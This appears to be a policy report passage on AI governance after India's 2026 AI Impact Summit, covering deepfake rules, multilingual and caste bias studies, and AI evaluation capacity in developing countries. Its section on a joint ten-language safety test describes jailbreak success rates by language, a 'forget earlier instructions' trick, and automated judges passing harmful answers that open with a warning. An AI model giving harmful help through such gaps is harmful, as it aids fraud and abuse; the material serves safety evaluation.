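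In March the ministry proposed a potentially more important change, which would make platforms comply with its advisories, guidelines and clarifications. It invited comments until 14 April in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026). In August an official said that the ministry might bring in this part separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry could then impose new duties about deepfakes by publishing a guideline instead of amending the rules. This would let it react quickly to new tools, but would remove much of the public consultation that improved the February rules.

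The main court cases concern the government's power to order content removed. On 4 February, before the synthetic content rules existed, comedian Kunal Kamra and senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani challenged an earlier amendment and Sahyog, the government's portal for sending removal notices (Mahajani, 2026, *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*). The social network X had already lost a similar case before a single judge in Karnataka and appealed. On 22 July the Supreme Court paused these cases while it considered the government's request that the Supreme Court hear them instead, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*.

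In September the Supreme Court also stayed a Gujarat High Court case in which the petitioner wanted stronger regulation of deepfakes, and it called for responses by 5 October, according to Roy's *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*. If Kamra and X win, the three-hour limit could be struck down along with the power to issue the orders, since both are in rule 3(1)(d). The duties to label content and embed metadata are in other rules and would probably remain in force.

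### Content control and trust infrastructure

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, made the most detailed case against the rules. *Trust in What We See* (2026), which it published around the start of the summit, calls for "trust infrastructure, not content control", meaning shared ways for people to check for themselves where content came from, rather than the power to decide what they may see. WITNESS prepared its comments on the draft rules with guidance from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and shares many of the foundation's concerns about the final rules.

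If a government gets a fake video of a candidate removed within three hours, fewer people will see it, but viewers will be no better at judging the next video. They may even become more suspicious of real footage if they know that videos are removed without explanation.

WITNESS also worries about the liar's dividend, which is the advantage that guilty people gain when everyone knows that videos can be fake. For example, a minister filmed taking a bribe could complain that the genuine footage is a deepfake impersonating him, and the platform would have two hours to decide. The platform could lose its legal protection by wrongly keeping the video, but it risks almost nothing by wrongly removing it. WITNESS makes this argument about the three-hour limit, but the two-hour limit is easier to abuse because a complaint from the minister is enough to start it.

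In WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), the organisation sets out four further objections:

- The rules name no open standard for metadata, so each platform can invent its own format, which other platforms may be unable to read.
- The required identifier points to the platform whose tool someone used, and doesn't show what AI did to the content.
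- Platforms must rely on detectors, although WITNESS's own benchmark found that these give inconsistent results across file types and contexts.
- Users whose content a platform removes or mislabels have no right under the rules to a notification or an appeal.

The point about open standards is the strongest. Modi asked for global standards, but a company can comply with India's rules by using a private code that no other company can read. If a video made in Bengaluru reaches a newsroom in Nairobi, a journalist there can't read the code. India could avoid this without writing C2PA into its law. WITNESS recommends California's approach, which requires companies to follow a widely accepted specification from an established standards body but lets them choose which one.

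WITNESS is less convincing when it argues that the burden falls on platforms and that AI developers have no matching duty to mark content at creation. Intermediaries that offer tools for making content must label it and embed metadata, and the ministry's answers rule out features such as "export without metadata". These duties seem to fit an online image generator quite well, and WITNESS admits that the wording might cover developers. Its objection does hold for the tool behind the fake candidate, because a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot control how people run it.

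The government has a good case for requiring fast removal. In its answers it lists fraud by impersonation, intimate images, sexual images of children and misinformation that threatens public order. If a video's views double every three hours, a clip with 1,000 views when the order arrives will have 2,000 by the new deadline, whereas it would have had about 4 million by the old one. A provenance record doesn't help a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic video, because the video harms her even if viewers know it is fake. WITNESS itself cites an analysis that found X's AI system, Grok, generating 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and accepts that intimate images and child abuse material need swift removal.

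Officials can also cite the changes they made after the consultation, when they limited the rules to images, video and sound, excluded routine editing, and dropped a requirement for visible labels to cover 10 per cent of the content. Vaishnaw argued at the summit that free speech relies on trust. He is right that widespread convincing fakes make honest speech less useful, but people also have to trust whoever decides what to remove.

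The case for speed is much weaker for defamation, or for a satirical clip that a local official dislikes, than for intimate images, but the three-hour limit is the same for all of them. The limit is also hard on smaller companies. Kumar expects that only large platforms with automated systems can realistically comply. A company with ten employees and no night shift will probably remove whatever an order names without looking at it closely.

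Some of the missing protections could be added without harming victims. A platform could take a video down within three hours, tell the uploader why, and have a person review any appeal within a day. This would quickly restore the bribery footage while keeping the intimate image offline. Before the rules were final, WITNESS asked for notice, appeals and published data on errors, but the ministry adopted none of them.

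A common provenance format would take longer, since camera makers, AI companies and platforms in many countries would have to use it. Vaishnaw's talks with more than 30 governments would be a natural place to agree on one. Those governments could also require platforms to keep provenance records when compressing uploads, which would help the photographer in Guwahati more than another label would.

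## Bias and harms that depend on language and place

An AI system is biased when it serves some groups worse or less fairly than others. Bias can hurt people even when everyone involved means well, unlike the deepfakes that India's rules target, which usually start with someone who wants to deceive.

Three kinds of bias and harm that depend on language and place came up in New Delhi. An AI system can be less accurate for some groups, as when speech software mishears farmers with a rural accent. It can produce stereotypes, for example by making every priest in its stories upper-caste and every sweeper a Dalit, from the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Its safeguards can also be weaker in some languages, so a chatbot might refuse to help with fraud when asked in English but help when asked in Telugu.

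Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If a company improves its chatbot's Telugu without training it to refuse dangerous requests in Telugu, the chatbot will give patients better medical advice but also give fraudsters better instructions.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of accuracy lost in translation at the summit launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, she described a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells a health service that her waters have broken. In the local language, her words literally mean "I have thrown away water". A nurse who speaks the language would send her to a health facility, but a chatbot that relies on the literal English may not classify her message as urgent.

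### What an average hides

A single overall score can easily hide a failure like this. Suppose a health chatbot answers 100,000 questions, 95 per cent of them in a language it handles well and 5 per cent in one it handles badly. It gets 2 per cent of the first group wrong and 30 per cent of the second. The 1,900 errors in the first group and 1,500 in the second give an overall error rate of 3.4 per cent. This looks low, but 44 per cent of the errors are in the 5 per cent of questions asked in the second language.

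The average also gives the developer a poor guide to what to fix.

| | Error rate for the 95% | Error rate for the 5% | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 30% | 3.4% |
| After halving errors for the majority | 1% | 30% | 2.45% |
| After halving errors for the minority | 2% | 15% | 2.65% |

A company that wants the best overall score should therefore work on the language that already scores well. In practice, halving a 30 per cent error rate may be much easier than halving a 2 per cent one, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it.

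Separate scores for each language would help, although each score would still be an average. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, pointed out at the launch that people in Nairobi speak Sheng, an urban mixture that some Kenyans don't count as Kiswahili, and that the Kiswahili spoken in Mombasa is different. A good score for Kiswahili might therefore not reflect how well a model works in either city.

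### Caste and religion

Most research on bias in language models has dealt with race and gender in rich countries. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, studied caste and religion in India. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for 500-word stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. In half of the prompts, they asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. They used the other half to study religion.

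The researchers also changed how strongly they hinted that the stories should vary. In one version, the model started afresh each time. In the other two, it had access to its earlier stories, and the researchers asked for "another" or "a different" one. They collected 100 stories for each combination, 7,200 in total, coded them by hand and compared them with census data.

When the model started afresh, it strongly overrepresented the "general" castes, those outside the groups that qualify for affirmative action. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, their share was 54 percentage points higher than their share of the population. The smallest gap for birth stories was 34 points, in Odisha. The model also overrepresented Hindus in all four states and for all three rituals.

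Asking for variety had inconsistent effects. The request for "another" birth story pushed the general castes below their share of the population in Rajasthan but left them heavily overrepresented in Uttar Pradesh. The religious imbalance hardly changed outside Odisha, where more stories featured tribal rituals. These stories rarely named a particular tribe, and about 18 per cent of all the stories from Odisha contained caste names that the researchers couldn't trace.

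Many families in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu and from the general castes, so no single story here is wrong. The bias is visible only across a hundred stories. Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect. If 80 per cent of the wedding stories in the training data were about Hindus, a model that always wrote the most likely story would write about Hindus every time. More varied training data would then help little unless it changed which story was most likely. The researchers couldn't inspect OpenAI's data, so this is a conjecture, but it would explain why Muslims, who make up 14 per cent of Indians and have a large written record, almost disappeared from the stories.

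*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests 11 models, some much newer than GPT-4 Turbo, for a different problem, which is whether they rely on stereotypes when they lack information. For example, a passage might say that one of two students cheated, but not which one. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A bias score of 0 means the model leans neither way, and the score rises towards 1 if it keeps choosing the student from the lower caste. In the "implicit" version, the passage hints at caste through a person's characteristics without naming it.

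Among models with downloadable weights, caste produced the highest implicit scores of any category. These scores averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Two proprietary models did better, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. Implicit caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14 when the passage gave enough information to answer the question. An official is therefore less likely to get a caste stereotype from a model when giving it a full case file than a vague description.

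These scores are limited by the multiple-choice format, which restricts a model to the answers researchers thought of. A model may also favour an option for reasons unrelated to caste, such as the option's wording. *IndiCASA* (2025), an Indian dataset covering caste, religion, disability, gender and economic status, avoids this format by letting models write freely and then scoring the text. Free writing is closer to how people use chatbots, but the result depends on the scoring software.

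### A joint safety test in ten languages

Stereotypes are only weakly related to safeguards, so safeguards need separate tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by public bodies from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore's AI safety institute. The test covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. India took no part, although most Telugu speakers live there.

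The test had four steps:

1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 tried to trick a model into ignoring its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. The rest dealt with privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and included some harmless questions.
2. People and translation software put the prompts into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked them. A few languages received only part of the set.
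3. Singapore ran the prompts on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Human annotators judged the answers too, and their verdict counted if the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent, a smaller gap than much of the discussion in New Delhi would suggest.

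Some individual results were much worse than the averages. When tested against jailbreaking, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Developers probably also did less safety training in those languages. On privacy, English did worse than the other languages, and for one model it was about 14 per cent behind the best of them.

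In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm. For a Kenyan ministry, the choice of model could matter more than the usual gap between Kiswahili and English. But Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so the ministry can't use them to choose a model.

Some answers were useless rather than dangerous. A Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was a woman's biological parent. The model replied in incoherent Telugu, then switched to English to discuss where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The answer reveals no private information, but it is unacceptable because it is irrelevant. A low score can therefore mean that a model helps criminals or that it can barely write the language, and a developer would need to know which.

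The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, as the judge often passed such answers because of the warning. This is a problem for testing hundreds of languages cheaply, because human annotators are the expensive part.

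The institutes mainly aimed to improve methods. They tested two models from 2024, used few annotators and mostly took results from a single run, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's models. The overall pattern has some support from Singapore's red-teaming challenge, which covered ten Asia-Pacific languages. Attacks there succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). The same group of institutes has since tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes.

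### Why a translated test may not fit

Abhishek Singh complained at the network's launch that developers test most models mainly in English, while India alone has 22 official languages. Translating the English tests may not be enough, because a translator might turn "my waters have broken" into a correct clinical phrase that no Malawian mother would use. A chatbot could then pass the test but fail to recognize the emergency when a mother describes it in her own words.

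Even a perfect translation of a benchmark keeps the original choice of questions, so translating the British benchmark would not add the missing questions about malaria in pregnancy. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tuberculosis in India.

Laws also differ between countries, so the same sentence in the same language can be a request for help with a crime in one and an ordinary question in another. In the joint test, the Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about malicious uses of AI then stopped working as tests, partly because of differences in the law.

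This objection is strong for health, family life and law, but weaker for jailbreaking. Many jailbreaks rely on tricks that work much the same way anywhere, such as telling a model to forget its earlier instructions. Translated prompts were enough to expose the weaknesses in Japanese and Korean. Their results are also easier to compare, since a model that fails more often on the same questions in Korean probably has a problem with Korean. If every country writes its own questions, a lower score might only mean that its questions were harder. The sensible course is to translate a small common set and write the rest locally.

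Writing tests locally takes time. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, built a set of tests called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who knew which words people use and how long an answer they want. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said in New Delhi that the company would like to do this for thousands of languages and perhaps millions of cultural settings, and that it must repeat the tests as systems change, but she didn't say how it would do so. Masakhane, which builds language data, works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

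Written questions can't detect some harms. Chair described a farming tool that gives women advice in a male-sounding voice. She argued that the voice could make matters worse where violence against women is common and the designers haven't consulted the community. This could happen even if all the advice were correct, so only people who watch the tool in use, or ask the women beforehand, are likely to notice the problem.

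### Whether bias is a safety matter

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told the same meeting that safety must cover bias, misinformation and environmental damage. If safety means the absence of unacceptable harm, he is clearly right about bias in the case of the woman whose waters have broken, but less clearly so when fairness and accuracy conflict.

Suppose a chatbot decides which pregnant women should go to a clinic at once. It misses 2 per cent of emergencies in English but 10 per cent in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, because it learned from less Chichewa data. If 100 of 2,000 women who write in Chichewa have an emergency, the chatbot misses 10 of them. The developer can make the Chichewa version more cautious so that it misses only 2, the same rate as in English, but it will then raise more false alarms among the other 1,900 women.

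| Chichewa version | Usual setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 2 |
| Women sent to a clinic unnecessarily | 95 | 380 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 81% |

The cautious setting gives Chichewa speakers the same protection against a missed emergency, but it makes the chatbot much less accurate. A developer who cares only about accuracy would therefore reject it, even though eight more women get urgent care. Whether it is safer overall depends on how that benefit compares with the harm of 285 more women making an unnecessary journey. If the clinic is an hour away, the cautious setting is surely better. If the clinic is a day away and already overcrowded, the extra patients could delay care for others, and the cautious setting might no longer be better.

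Treating bias as a safety matter helps in this case because it directs attention to how the errors affect people. But reducing bias doesn't always improve safety. The developer could also close the gap by making the English version miss 10 per cent of emergencies, which would treat both groups equally but harm more women.

In the caste study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about marriages between castes far more often than they happen, though such marriages are still taboo in many Indian families. Seth and colleagues think the model may have picked the bride's and the groom's castes independently, whereas real couples don't pair at random. If three groups make up 30, 50 and 20 per cent of a population, random pairing gives couples from different groups 62 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3² − 0.5² − 0.2²).

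The researchers had expected too few such marriages, and would have counted that as bias because it presents these couples as abnormal. By that standard, the inaccurate stories are fairer than accurate ones would be. In fiction, the inaccuracy seems harmless and may even do some good. But many of the stories also show families coming to accept the match. A young couple who ask a chatbot how their parents will react need an accurate answer, even if the facts are unfair, because some families respond with violence and the same optimism could put the couple in danger.

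The shortage of Muslim weddings in the stories is less clearly a safety problem. It can insult people and gradually shape readers' idea of who counts as a normal Indian, but it is hard to show that a particular story harmed anyone or to say how much harm is unacceptable. The shortage is a good reason to criticise a model, but counting it as a safety failure alongside missed medical emergencies would make it harder for a ministry with one tester to decide what to test first.

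### What the companies promised

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are the summit's most direct response to these problems. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven of the thirteen signatories, seven from abroad (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four from India (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). All seven foreign companies had also signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

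xAI and Mistral AI, which both signed at Seoul, are not among the eleven names listed. But the list is missing two names, so their absence doesn't show that they were the two companies Ravindran said had declined.

In the first pledge, companies promise to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They can do this themselves or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The pledge requires little new work from some signatories, since Anthropic has published usage reports since early 2025 and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT later that year.

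The statistics will be more useful if companies divide them finely. Malawi's government would learn almost nothing from a worldwide figure for the share of conversations about health. Figures by country and language could show that thousands of people already ask about pregnancy in Chichewa, which would be a strong argument for testing that use first. But the pledge's stated purpose is economic, so companies may well publish figures on coding and office work instead.

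Under the second pledge, on evaluation across languages and cultures, companies can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. That is reasonable, since nobody yet knows the best way to run these tests. But a company could test three languages, keep the results private and plausibly claim to have met the pledge.

It is unclear whether the second pledge is about safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety testing to more languages, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the two pledges "a pair of safety commitments". But Abhishek Singh, whose team negotiated the pledges, spoke of multilingual performance benchmarks, and *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*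 (Perrigo, 2026) noted that the commitments did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks. A company could meet Singh's description by showing that its chatbot writes good Telugu, without checking whether it refuses to help with fraud in Telugu.

Companies already have a commercial reason to improve accuracy, because customers won't pay for a chatbot that writes badly in their language. They have much less reason to improve safeguards. Amir Banifatemi, who heads responsible AI at the IT company Cognizant, said at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and that companies won't give safety enough attention until there is one. If he is right, the pledge will speed up work on accuracy more than work on safeguards.

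At the time of the summit, Anthropic had the most specific plan. It planned evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya (language data), Digital Green (farming) and Adalat AI (courts). Local partners should help with the problem of translated tests, but a company that chooses its own partners can also choose which results to publish.

Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and they want companies to regularly publish the results of tests on their own models. Developers could easily meet the second demand by publishing, for every language a model officially supports, how often it gives wrong medical answers and how often jailbreaks succeed. The OECD could ask for these figures in the second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework, which Brookings reports is already under way.

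Independent evaluation is harder because it takes money, access to models and people who speak the languages. A team can take part in a test without evaluating independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers in the joint test but did not choose the models or the measures.

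## Who can test AI systems: evaluation capacity in developing countries

Kenya's team in the joint test could judge answers in Kiswahili, but that is only one part of evaluation capacity. A country that wants to test AI systems itself also needs trained people, computing power, access to the models, test data that fits local conditions, and the authority to act on the results. A shortage of any one of these can make the others useless. A health ministry with excellent Kiswahili questions can't use them without access to a model, and finding a dangerous fault doesn't protect patients if the ministry has no power to act on it.

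| Part | What it involves | What the Trusted AI Commons could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Programmers, statisticians, native speakers, and doctors or lawyers who know the field | Guides and examples, but no salaries |
| Computing power | Chips to run downloadable models, or money to query commercial ones | Nothing |
| Access to models | An account, a download or an agreement with the developer | Nothing |
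| Local test data | Questions and reference answers that fit the language, the law and the health system | Whatever others have contributed |
| Authority to act | The power to refuse a purchase, order a repair or stop a use | Nothing |

Test data is best suited to a shared repository, but it is very scarce. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey in which many languages with millions of users appeared in only one benchmark. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) announced a benchmark for culturally specific risks, with a first release to researchers planned for summer 2026.

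The authority to act on test results is the easiest part of evaluation capacity to overlook. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where courts, regulators and the press "convert disclosure into consequences". If a test shows that welfare software wrongly flags poor families, a court in one country might suspend the software, while a ministry in another might take no action.

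### The Partnership on AI study

The most detailed account of these shortages is *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published in February 2026 by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. In it, Dias examines why developing countries have so little assurance, meaning the whole process of testing, auditing and certifying a system that gives others reason to rely on it. She drew on desk research, advice from the organisation's working group on assurance, and interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

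Twenty interviews are enough to identify the obstacles testers face, but not to show how common each one is. The interviewees came from civil society, assurance firms and universities, so Dias's finding that governments lack the political will to pay for testing is based mostly on the views of people who want governments to pay for it. They are probably right, but a finance minister might explain the lack of funding differently.

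The clearest gap is in funding. Dias puts India's initial allocation for trust and safety at about $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million. In 2025 the American, British, EU and Canadian institutes received $82 million, $65 million, $51 million and $36.5 million. The figures aren't fully comparable, because an initial allocation isn't an annual budget and salaries are lower in India. But neither difference is nearly large enough to explain a ratio of more than 30 to 1 between Britain and India.

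Skilled people are scarce too, partly because many of them leave for better-paid jobs in rich countries. Short courses help in part. AI Safety Asia, a training organisation, gave one group of Indonesian officials a two-day course and another a four-day course. After four days, an official can ask a supplier much better questions but can't run a serious attempt to break its model.

Some of the obstacles are legal. To assess AI safety without breaking data protection laws, AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, used blockchain cryptography and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on local devices. Dias thinks that removing names and other identifying details could have protected people just as well at a fraction of the cost. That is too optimistic for detailed medical records, where an unusual illness and a village can be enough to identify someone, but more plausible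 for short test questions.

Governments may also be afraid to use their authority. The EU drew threats of tariffs over its AI Act, which requires foreign companies to document and assess their systems. Dias expects a similar reaction if developing countries impose such requirements, and most of them have less bargaining power than the EU, especially if they depend on foreign aid. One of her interviewees said that the companies doing assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, because rich countries' laws require it. Those laws may therefore lead to more testing in developing countries than local laws do.

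Dias recommends that countries:

- decide what to test through a national assessment of AI risks
- choose methods that suit local conditions
- invest in people, equipment and funding
- set criteria through laws, guidelines or technical standards
- cooperate with other countries, including through a new global network for assurance

This covers nearly everything a government could do, so it is less useful to one that can afford only one or two items. Her advice on priorities is more practical. When resources are scarce, she would start with critical uses such as health, education and finance, and with checks on how organisations manage AI, which take less equipment than testing the models. Such checks could show that the supplier of a Bhojpuri chatbot has a complaints procedure and a named safety officer, but not whether the chatbot gives correct dosages.

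Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* called the working group's focus on technical tools necessary but insufficient. It also pointed to weak demand for independent assurance and to developers' lack of incentive to open their models to outsiders, neither of which a repository can fix.

### A budget for 22 languages

If India tested a chatbot in all 22 of its official languages, for 10 kinds of harm, with 50 prompts for each combination, the test would produce 22 × 10 × 50 = 11,000 answers. If two people rated each answer and took two minutes each, the rating would take about 733 hours of work for one version of one model.

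Each language has 500 answers, so each rater has about 17 hours of work. At an assumed $10 an hour, the whole exercise costs only about $7,300. Finding 44 suitable raters, two for each language, is harder, because they must be able to recognise a dangerous answer about medicine in languages such as Santali or Bodo.

Writing and checking 11,000 prompts would take about 3,700 hours, five times as long as the rating, if one person needs 15 minutes to write a good prompt and a second needs 5 minutes to check it. Adapting an existing test is slow as well. Dias describes how a team made an Indian version of a well-known English benchmark for social bias. The team checked the question templates by hand, removed or rewrote those that didn't fit, and had people confirm that the rest were relevant. It then translated them by machine into seven languages, had human translators correct the results, and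 devised new ways of scoring, all before testing any model. But countries can reuse prompts, so a well-stocked Commons would save the most time here.

Rating is a recurring cost. If India tested five chatbots and each company updated its model four times a year, rating them would take about 14,700 hours a year, or roughly eight full-time jobs. India could afford that even with $2 million. A small country would struggle to do the same for all its languages, though it might not need to.

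Fifty prompts per combination is also a small sample. A chatbot that gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts about fraud in Telugu could still fail about 6 per cent of the time. Testers need about 300 prompts without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Rating one model with 300 prompts for every combination would take 4,400 hours.

Computing costs depend on how testers reach the model. A company that sells access to a chatbot runs it on its own chips and charges testers for each query, so 11,000 short prompts would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. Testers have to run a downloadable model on chips they own or rent. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it won't fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. Dias reports that renting chips from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on how powerful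 they are.

HELM, a broad evaluation that Stanford University published in 2022, covered 30 models with more than 17 million queries, over 50 times as many per model as in the Indian example. Dias reports that it took about $38,000 in fees for closed models and 19,500 hours of chip time for open ones. Prices have fallen steeply since 2022.

Many of Dias's interviewees called the shortage of computing power a major obstacle, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends giving more of it to safety researchers who work on neglected languages. Their argument is strong for research that retrains models or tests AI agents on long tasks. But clinicians' time limits the checking of a health chatbot's answers more than computing power does.

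A country with little money can also run a smaller test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice to first identify the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, then start with light testing and go deeper only where it finds something. Malawi's health ministry, for example, might only need to decide whether to offer one chatbot to pregnant women in Chichewa. If the test used 100 prompts on each of three dangers, two raters could finish in ten hours each.

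### What automated grading saves and misses

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade the answers. The model can grade 11,000 answers in an afternoon for very little money, and it applies the same instructions to every answer, while people become less consistent when they are tired.

An AI grader's mistakes are harder to spot in languages for which it has little training data. Future Ethics, a group with a project on tests for South and Southeast Asian languages, says the available data is mostly formal writing, so the grader has seen too little slang and too few of the mixed-language sentences that multilingual people use. Models also read text in fragments called tokens. A single Tamil word can carry as much meaning as an English phrase, and standard software splits it in arbitrary places. This probably makes grading less reliable, and it certainly makes it more expensive, since companies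 charge by the token. Future Ethics also warns that there are too few good benchmarks in these languages for evaluators to tell when a model only appears to understand them. Evaluators could therefore be relying on a grader whose error rate nobody has measured.

In the joint test, the automated judge disagreed with people on 15 per cent of Telugu answers, which could greatly distort a result. If a chatbot gave 500 answers in Telugu, 100 of them harmful, the judge would disagree with people on 75. If it passed 60 harmful answers and wrongly failed 15 safe ones, it would report 55 failures, a rate of 11 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

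Checking only the answers that the judge failed would correct the 15 false alarms but miss the 60 harmful answers it passed, so people have to read some of the passed answers too. If two raters read all 55 failures and a random 100 of the 445 passes, they should find about 13 harmful answers among the passes, enough to estimate roughly how many the judge missed. This takes about 10 hours instead of 33. If all 22 languages were like this one, the whole test would take about 230 hours of human work. Automation would save around two-thirds of the rating time, but India would still need raters in every language.

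### Institutes and networks in late 2026

It is unclear whether India has an AI safety institute. The government announced one in January 2025, and in September 2026 Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described it as established. A week later, an opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), argued that the country still needed one. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add to its 13 research projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Most likely, the institute had a name, plans and a set of funded projects by October, but India had not yet legally set it up.

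At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Taken literally, this is wrong. IndiCASA tests for Indian stereotypes, and Dias describes how Tattle, an Indian civil society group, worked with social workers, journalists and others to write roughly 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sexual crimes. Tattle did build on frameworks from MLCommons, however. Vatsa's claim is also more defensible if he means that the world's leading developers don't use independent Indian tests.

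India has also not decided what authority its testers should have. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, whose company AiEnsured tests AI systems, told Business Standard that he wants a regulator that can demand tests, order repairs and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian company trains a frontier model, but impose binding rules on uses such as hiring, credit and public services. Padmanabhuni's company might profit from compulsory testing, but his point about independence is sound. Mangalwedhe's division suits most developing countries better, because a government that can't delay a release in California can still forbid a local bank from using the model to decide on loans. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. The paper was overdue in early December, and the ministry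 cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Britain has coordinated the renamed network of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, since December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them. India, which hosted the summit, is not a member. Neither are Brazil and China, although *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a report by the Centre for Communication Governance at an Indian law university, includes both among countries with existing or planned institutes.

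Membership matters because the network is starting to define what counts as a good test. In mid-2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, recording what happened, and finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators anywhere can use this guidance, but members decide what to work on next. They have chosen AI agents, while a country outside the network might have preferred work on grading answers in Telugu. Members also have their own interests. Before the New Delhi summit, the US institute said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

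In July an Indian minister told a UN meeting in Geneva that developing countries must first close their capacity gaps to take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Kenya's experience suggests that taking part can come first and help build capacity. Despite having few resources, its team gained practice by joining a multinational test that it could not have run alone.

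The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi on 20 February, is meant for places that may not have an institute for years. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps. At the launch, in the Digital Watch transcript, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab set out five projects for the first year:

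- benchmarks for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, with ITS Rio, including work on labour markets
- tests of whether AI health tools help clinicians

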